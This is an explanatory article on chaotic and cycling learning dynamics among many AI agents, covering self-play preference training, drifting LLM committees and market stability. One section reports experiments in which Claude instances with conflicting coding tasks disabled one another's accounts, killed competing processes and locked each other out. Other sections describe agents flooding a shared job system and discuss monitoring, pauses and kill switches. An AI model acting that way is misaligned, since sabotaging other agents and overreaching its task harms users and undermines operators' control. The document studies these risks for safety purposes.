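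The construction starts from a known chaotic system of three populations whose members also play against their own kind. It copies each population and lets the originals play only against the copies. The chaos therefore requires every agent to start with exactly the same strategy as its copy, and such starting points take up zero volume in the space of possible starting points. In ten simulations where the originals and their copies started about 0.00001 apart, the gap grew until the symmetry broke. Four agents ended up with a single action each, but the other two kept cycling, so play did not settle in these runs either. Small differences at the start determined which cycle they reached.

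### When large groups do settle

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) reaches a far more optimistic result for large games. It considers games without ties that have a *pure* Nash equilibrium, in which every player uses one definite action. In each round, every player either repeats their last action or, with some fixed probability, switches to the best reply to what the others just did. When there are many players and few actions, this rule is certain to reach a pure equilibrium eventually in all but a small fraction of these games, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

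The proof uses a graph like Biggar and Papadimitriou's, but with arrows only for switches to a best reply. In nearly all of these games, a path of arrows leads from every combination that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. Most of the games also contain cycles, but play cannot stay in one forever, because players switch at random and there is always some chance that they switch in an order that leads to an equilibrium.

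This is compatible with the spread of instability that Sanders and colleagues found in 2018, because the two results differ in almost every assumption. Johnston and colleagues use random switching between definite actions, whereas the players in the 2018 model adjust their probabilities smoothly and without randomness, so they can follow a cycle indefinitely. The 2018 theory also fixes the number of players and lets the number of actions grow. Johnston and colleagues report that in that setting the share of games with the required paths stays below one even in the limit. Their result also excludes games without a pure equilibrium, which make up about 37% of large games with independent random payoffs, and it puts no bound on how long convergence takes, which could be very long with many players.

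Even in the 2018 model, players can restore stability by forgetting faster or by exploring more (choosing less sharply between good and bad actions). Both raise α/β. But this remedy relies on players adjusting in small steps. In *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) added forgetting to the two-route game and found that it can replace chaos with a cycle that repeats every two rounds. If drivers forget half of their accumulated experience each round and react strongly enough, they follow this cycle whenever the first route's equilibrium share is between one third and two thirds. Without forgetting, every share except exactly one half leads to chaos.

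However, forgetting also makes the equilibrium itself easier to destabilise. In the example with identical routes, a memory loss rate of α changes the factor that multiplies L each round from 1 − a/2 to 1 − α − a/2. When drivers already overshoot, this makes the factor more negative. The threshold for a falls from 4 to 4 − 2α, so drivers who forget half their experience each round stop converging at a = 3. Exploration does help here, because a smaller ε lowers a directly.

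Convergence also depends on how many others each agent plays. In the random games, every player's payoff depends on everyone else's action. Suppose instead that each agent has two actions and plays separate games with only k neighbours. Let c be the most that one neighbour can change the payoff difference between an agent's two actions. In continuous time, forgetting shrinks a gap between two trajectories' log-odds at rate α/β, and the neighbours widen it at a rate of at most kc/4, because a probability changes by at most a quarter as much as its log-odds. So if α/β exceeds kc/4, all trajectories approach a single fixed point, however many agents the network contains.

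In Jordan's example, Matching Pennies on a ring, k = 1 and c = 4 if each player wins or loses 1 against the player before. With three players, the equilibrium is stable if α/β is above 0.5. With five players, the threshold rises to 0.81, so adding players makes convergence harder at first, but the threshold never exceeds 1, however long the ring is.

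## What follows for the safety of systems of many AI agents?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which Piliouras co-authored, applies these results to AI safety. The paper explains that only agents' actions and surroundings change if the agents never adapt, but if they do adapt, their strategies also change, in ways determined by their learning rules. Together, the agents then form a dynamical system that can settle, cycle or become chaotic.

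Two common safety checks miss cycles and chaos. Testing an agent alone leaves out the other agents, whose strategies partly determine how its own strategy changes. Checking that an equilibrium is desirable doesn't help if play never reaches it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning rule that finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions but can cycle when several agents use it.

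The most practical example from Hammond and colleagues is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is the best choice whatever the others bid, so the auctioneer can expect honest bids. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Paes Leme and others (2024) on automated bidding agents in such auctions. The agents' bids can be unstable and fail to converge to the true values, so the auctioneer can no longer count on honest bids. Cycling is not necessarily harmful, but it does harm here because the auctioneer was relying on a property that holds only at the equilibrium.

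As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos in frontier AI systems. Most of the evidence came from small, abstract games with simple learners.

### How deployed models adapt

The theorems concern agents that update their strategies by a fixed rule. A deployed language model's weights usually don't change, but the model can adapt through its context (the text it is working from), through notes stored between sessions, or when its developer retrains it.

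Retraining is closest to the theory, at least when the training data include the results of interactions with other agents. It makes successful actions more likely, by an amount that depends on a step size. But developers retrain in large, infrequent batches, each on their own schedule.

AI agents' stored notes resemble the running payoff totals in regularized learning, and deleting old notes resembles memory loss. But the theorems about regularized learning don't carry over, because an agent may not turn its notes into choices by the same rule.

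The theory applies least directly to models that adapt through their context. A conversation between models is still a dynamical system, because each message depends on the text before it. But its state is a text instead of a set of probabilities, and there may be no payoffs. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how such conversations behave.

### Training on preferences by self-play

One kind of training does use regularized learning almost exactly as the theorems describe it. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual methods give each answer a single quality score, which cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank answers A, B and C from best to worst, one as ABC, one as BCA and one as CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

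An alternative is to treat the comparison as a game in which two copies of the model each give an answer and the preferred answer wins. The two win probabilities add up to one, so subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum. A model at the Nash equilibrium wins at least half the time against any other model. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, study a method based on this game, Direct Nash Optimization. In its exact form, the method is multiplicative weights, where each answer's payoff is its win rate against the current model.

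Suppose the model starts by giving answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With a step size of 6, three updates change these to 42%, 13% and 45%, so C replaces A as the most likely answer. The product of the three probabilities falls at every update unless they are all equal, so the model keeps moving away from the equilibrium while its most likely answer keeps changing. If training stops when the model nearly always answers C, a rival that always answers B would win about two thirds of the comparisons.

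With small enough steps, the average of all the models produced during training comes close to the equilibrium. But a developer normally releases only the last model, which may not be close to it. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) calls averaging over all past models "prohibitive", because the developer would have to store and run every one of them.

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm makes a trial update, then takes the real step using the win rates measured at the trial point. This resembles the optimistic updates that restore convergence in zero-sum games. A penalty of strength β also pulls the model towards a fixed reference model. Each update multiplies the model's accumulated scores by 1 − ηβ, where η is the step size, so the penalty acts like forgetting. They prove that the final model converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, and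 that the error shrinks by the same factor at each update. If the comparisons are noisy, the error stops shrinking at a level proportional to the noise's variance.

In a test on a model with two billion parameters, a method with the trial step beat the reference model in about 77% of comparisons, against about 73% for a method without it. However, the penalty moves the equilibrium. A weaker penalty moves it less but slows convergence. *COMAL* (2024) avoids this trade-off by replacing the reference model with the current one whenever progress stops, and proves that the final model then converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

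It is less clear how often cycling spoils real training runs. Tsai and colleagues kept a single model from each run, which gives up the theoretical guarantee, but Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o still rose from 31.7% to 45.3% after three iterations. Three iterations are too few to reveal a cycle, though, and a model can improve against a fixed opponent while cycling relative to its own earlier versions. GPT-4o also rated the training answers and judged the results. *S-SPPO* (2026) traces one form of instability to a different source, judges that confidently prefer one of two answers with the same meaning.

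*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) reports no general guarantee that no-regret self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium when there are more than two players. In self-play, a single developer controls every copy and can change the learning rule if training goes wrong, but nobody has that control over a market of agents from different companies.

### Committees that drift apart

The best evidence on models with fixed weights comes from *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), in which committees of five language-model agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each of three options, with access to the committee's current preferences and the last 15 arguments. The 12 scenarios covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and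 AI governance, with two on each.

In the main experiment, Shimao and colleagues removed all randomness by running a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single graphics processor with settings that made repeated runs identical. They then varied only the wording or formatting of each scenario, using 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings, and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

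The committees' preferences still drifted apart over the rounds in nearly all scenarios, and the final decision often changed. Wording had some effect on decisions even when the agents judged once, independently, and discussion usually increased that effect, though not in every setting.

A separate experiment used commercial models through their APIs. Shimao and colleagues repeated the same run about 20 times with the sampling temperature at zero, which many users expect to give nearly identical results. They measured the average distance between the runs' preferences and fitted an exponential growth rate to rounds 3 to 20. In one health scenario, the rates per round were:

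| Committee | Without assigned roles | With assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| Five different models | 0.095 | 0.052 |

At a rate of 0.022, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.5 between rounds 3 and 20. At 0.095, it grows fivefold.

Shimao and colleagues describe the rate as a practical index of instability and don't claim to have proved chaos. The rate is not a Lyapunov exponent, because a rewording can't be made arbitrarily small and 20 rounds is a short run. A positive rate also doesn't establish that the runs separate exponentially. If fresh noise in every round pushed the runs apart without amplification, the distance between them would grow like the square root of the number of rounds, and the same fit would give a rate of about 0.05. Runs that separated at a constant speed would give about 0.10. The deterministic experiment rules out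 noise as the explanation, but not steady drift. It does establish that harmless rewordings can change a committee's decision, which matters whether or not the dynamics are chaotic.

Shimao and colleagues cut the agents' memory from 15 arguments to 3, which with five agents means from three full rounds to less than one. The rate of divergence fell in all four scenarios where they tried this. This fits Sanders and colleagues' finding that forgetting stabilises play, but a committee with so little memory may simply be discussing less. Some divergence remained, and Shimao and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions got better or worse.

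### Groups that settle

Other groups of models settle, sometimes too much. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents talk without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages soon stayed close to where it began. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten, on a scale where zero means identical in meaning. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely.

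Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including mixing models, adding agents and training for diversity. None reliably restored coherent variety. Raising one model's sampling temperature from 0 to 2 made its vocabulary about 36 times as large, but its range of meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02. A single model reading its own output showed a similar slowdown, so interaction between agents may not be the cause.

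This is compatible with the committee results, because a committee can keep making similar arguments and still end up recommending a different option, and Kong and colleagues gave their agents nothing to decide. But their result shows that long interaction between language models doesn't generally make everything diverge.

Agents with conflicting instructions can also reach a settlement after escalation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes runs in which three instances of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without being told about the others. All the models tested soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began disabling one another's accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes.

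The outcome over the next four hours depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking out the others or did not settle. These agents adapted only through what they saw and remembered during the run, and the same starting conflict could lead to a stable truce or continuing retaliation. A stable outcome was not necessarily what the users wanted, because at most one of the three incompatible instructions could be carried out.

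Communication can make agents' behavior steadier. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had small language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In some games, each player could send a one-sentence message before every move. Lore and Heydari averaged the cooperation rate in each round over 100 games and measured how far it strayed from a smooth curve. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, in a neutral setting, messages reduced the typical deviation from 0.37 to 0.06. Messages also made play steadier in most other combinations of model and setting, but less steady in a few.

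The figure of 0.37 also means that the 100 separate games were swinging in step, although no player could see any other game. Independent fluctuations would mostly cancel out in the average and would not produce deviations this large.

### Feedback and identical moves

Agents can act in step for two reasons. In a *feedback loop*, they respond to the effects of one another's behaviour, as in Matching Pennies. They can also make the same move at the same time because they are similar and receive the same signal. If the agents can no longer observe one another's effects, the feedback loop stops, but the identical moves caused by a shared signal continue.

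Anthropic's experiments include clear cases of agents making identical moves. When 30 agents based on the same model started a software project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

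The flash crash of 6 May 2010 probably involved both mechanisms. The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level in the same period the day before. Hammond and colleagues present the crash as a feedback loop between trading algorithms, but also note that instability can arise when many similar agents act on the same signal. Later studies concluded that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash without causing it. The crash is therefore weak evidence for the theorems specifically about learning. Algorithms with fixed rules can also form a feedback loop if they sell when prices fall and their selling pushes prices down further.

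In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech given in June, Breeden (2026) mainly warns that AI agents could amplify market swings in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers. Breeden adds that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), which simulates a market where language models manage portfolios.

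Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025), however, found that language models follow the crowd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated classic herding experiments with the models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their own private information and less on market trends, which could mean fewer bubbles. But agents that ignore the crowd can still all sell at once if they interpret the same news in the same way.

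### What developers and regulators could do

The best-supported measure is to test whole populations of agents, and to repeat the test with small changes that shouldn't matter. Shimao and colleagues' experiment can serve as a design for such tests, and it found changes in decisions that a single run would have missed. But twenty versions can be too few. If one rewording in ten changes a decision, a test of 20 rewordings will miss the problem about 12% of the time.

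The population of agents tested also has to resemble the one in use. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired models of different sizes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves, but every pairing with the 8-billion-parameter model ended in mutual defection. Testing each model only against itself would not have revealed this.

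Theory strongly supports monitoring day-to-day behaviour, but there is little practical evidence for it. In the congestion game, for example, an operator who recorded only two-day averages would have missed the daily swings between routes. Operators therefore have to record behaviour at intervals shorter than the fastest cycle that would matter. They should also track whether different agents act alike at the same moment, which can happen even when each agent's own behaviour looks normal. No experiment described here tested whether such monitoring would catch a problem among deployed agents in time to act.

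The case for limiting reaction speed is more mixed. Slower learning stabilises the congestion game, but in zero-sum games it only slows the outward drift of ordinary multiplicative weights. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour leaves a set range, or limits on the size and frequency of learning updates. Breeden raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches. Exchanges have paused trading before, including briefly during the flash crash. A pause gives people time to intervene, but similar agents may make the same move again when it ends. Hammond and colleagues also suggest limiting how many agents interact. In the network games described earlier, stability depended on how many neighbours each agent had rather than on the total number of agents, so limiting connections might be enough.

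Using a wider variety of models should make agents less likely to all make the same move, but it may make feedback worse. In the health scenario without assigned roles, committees of five different models diverged about four times as fast as committees of five copies of one model. An operator who mixes models to prevent a simultaneous rush would therefore also need to test the mixture for divergence. A developer can usually test only its own agents. When agents come from competing companies, the exchange or platform where they meet would have to run the test, or a regulator would have to require it.
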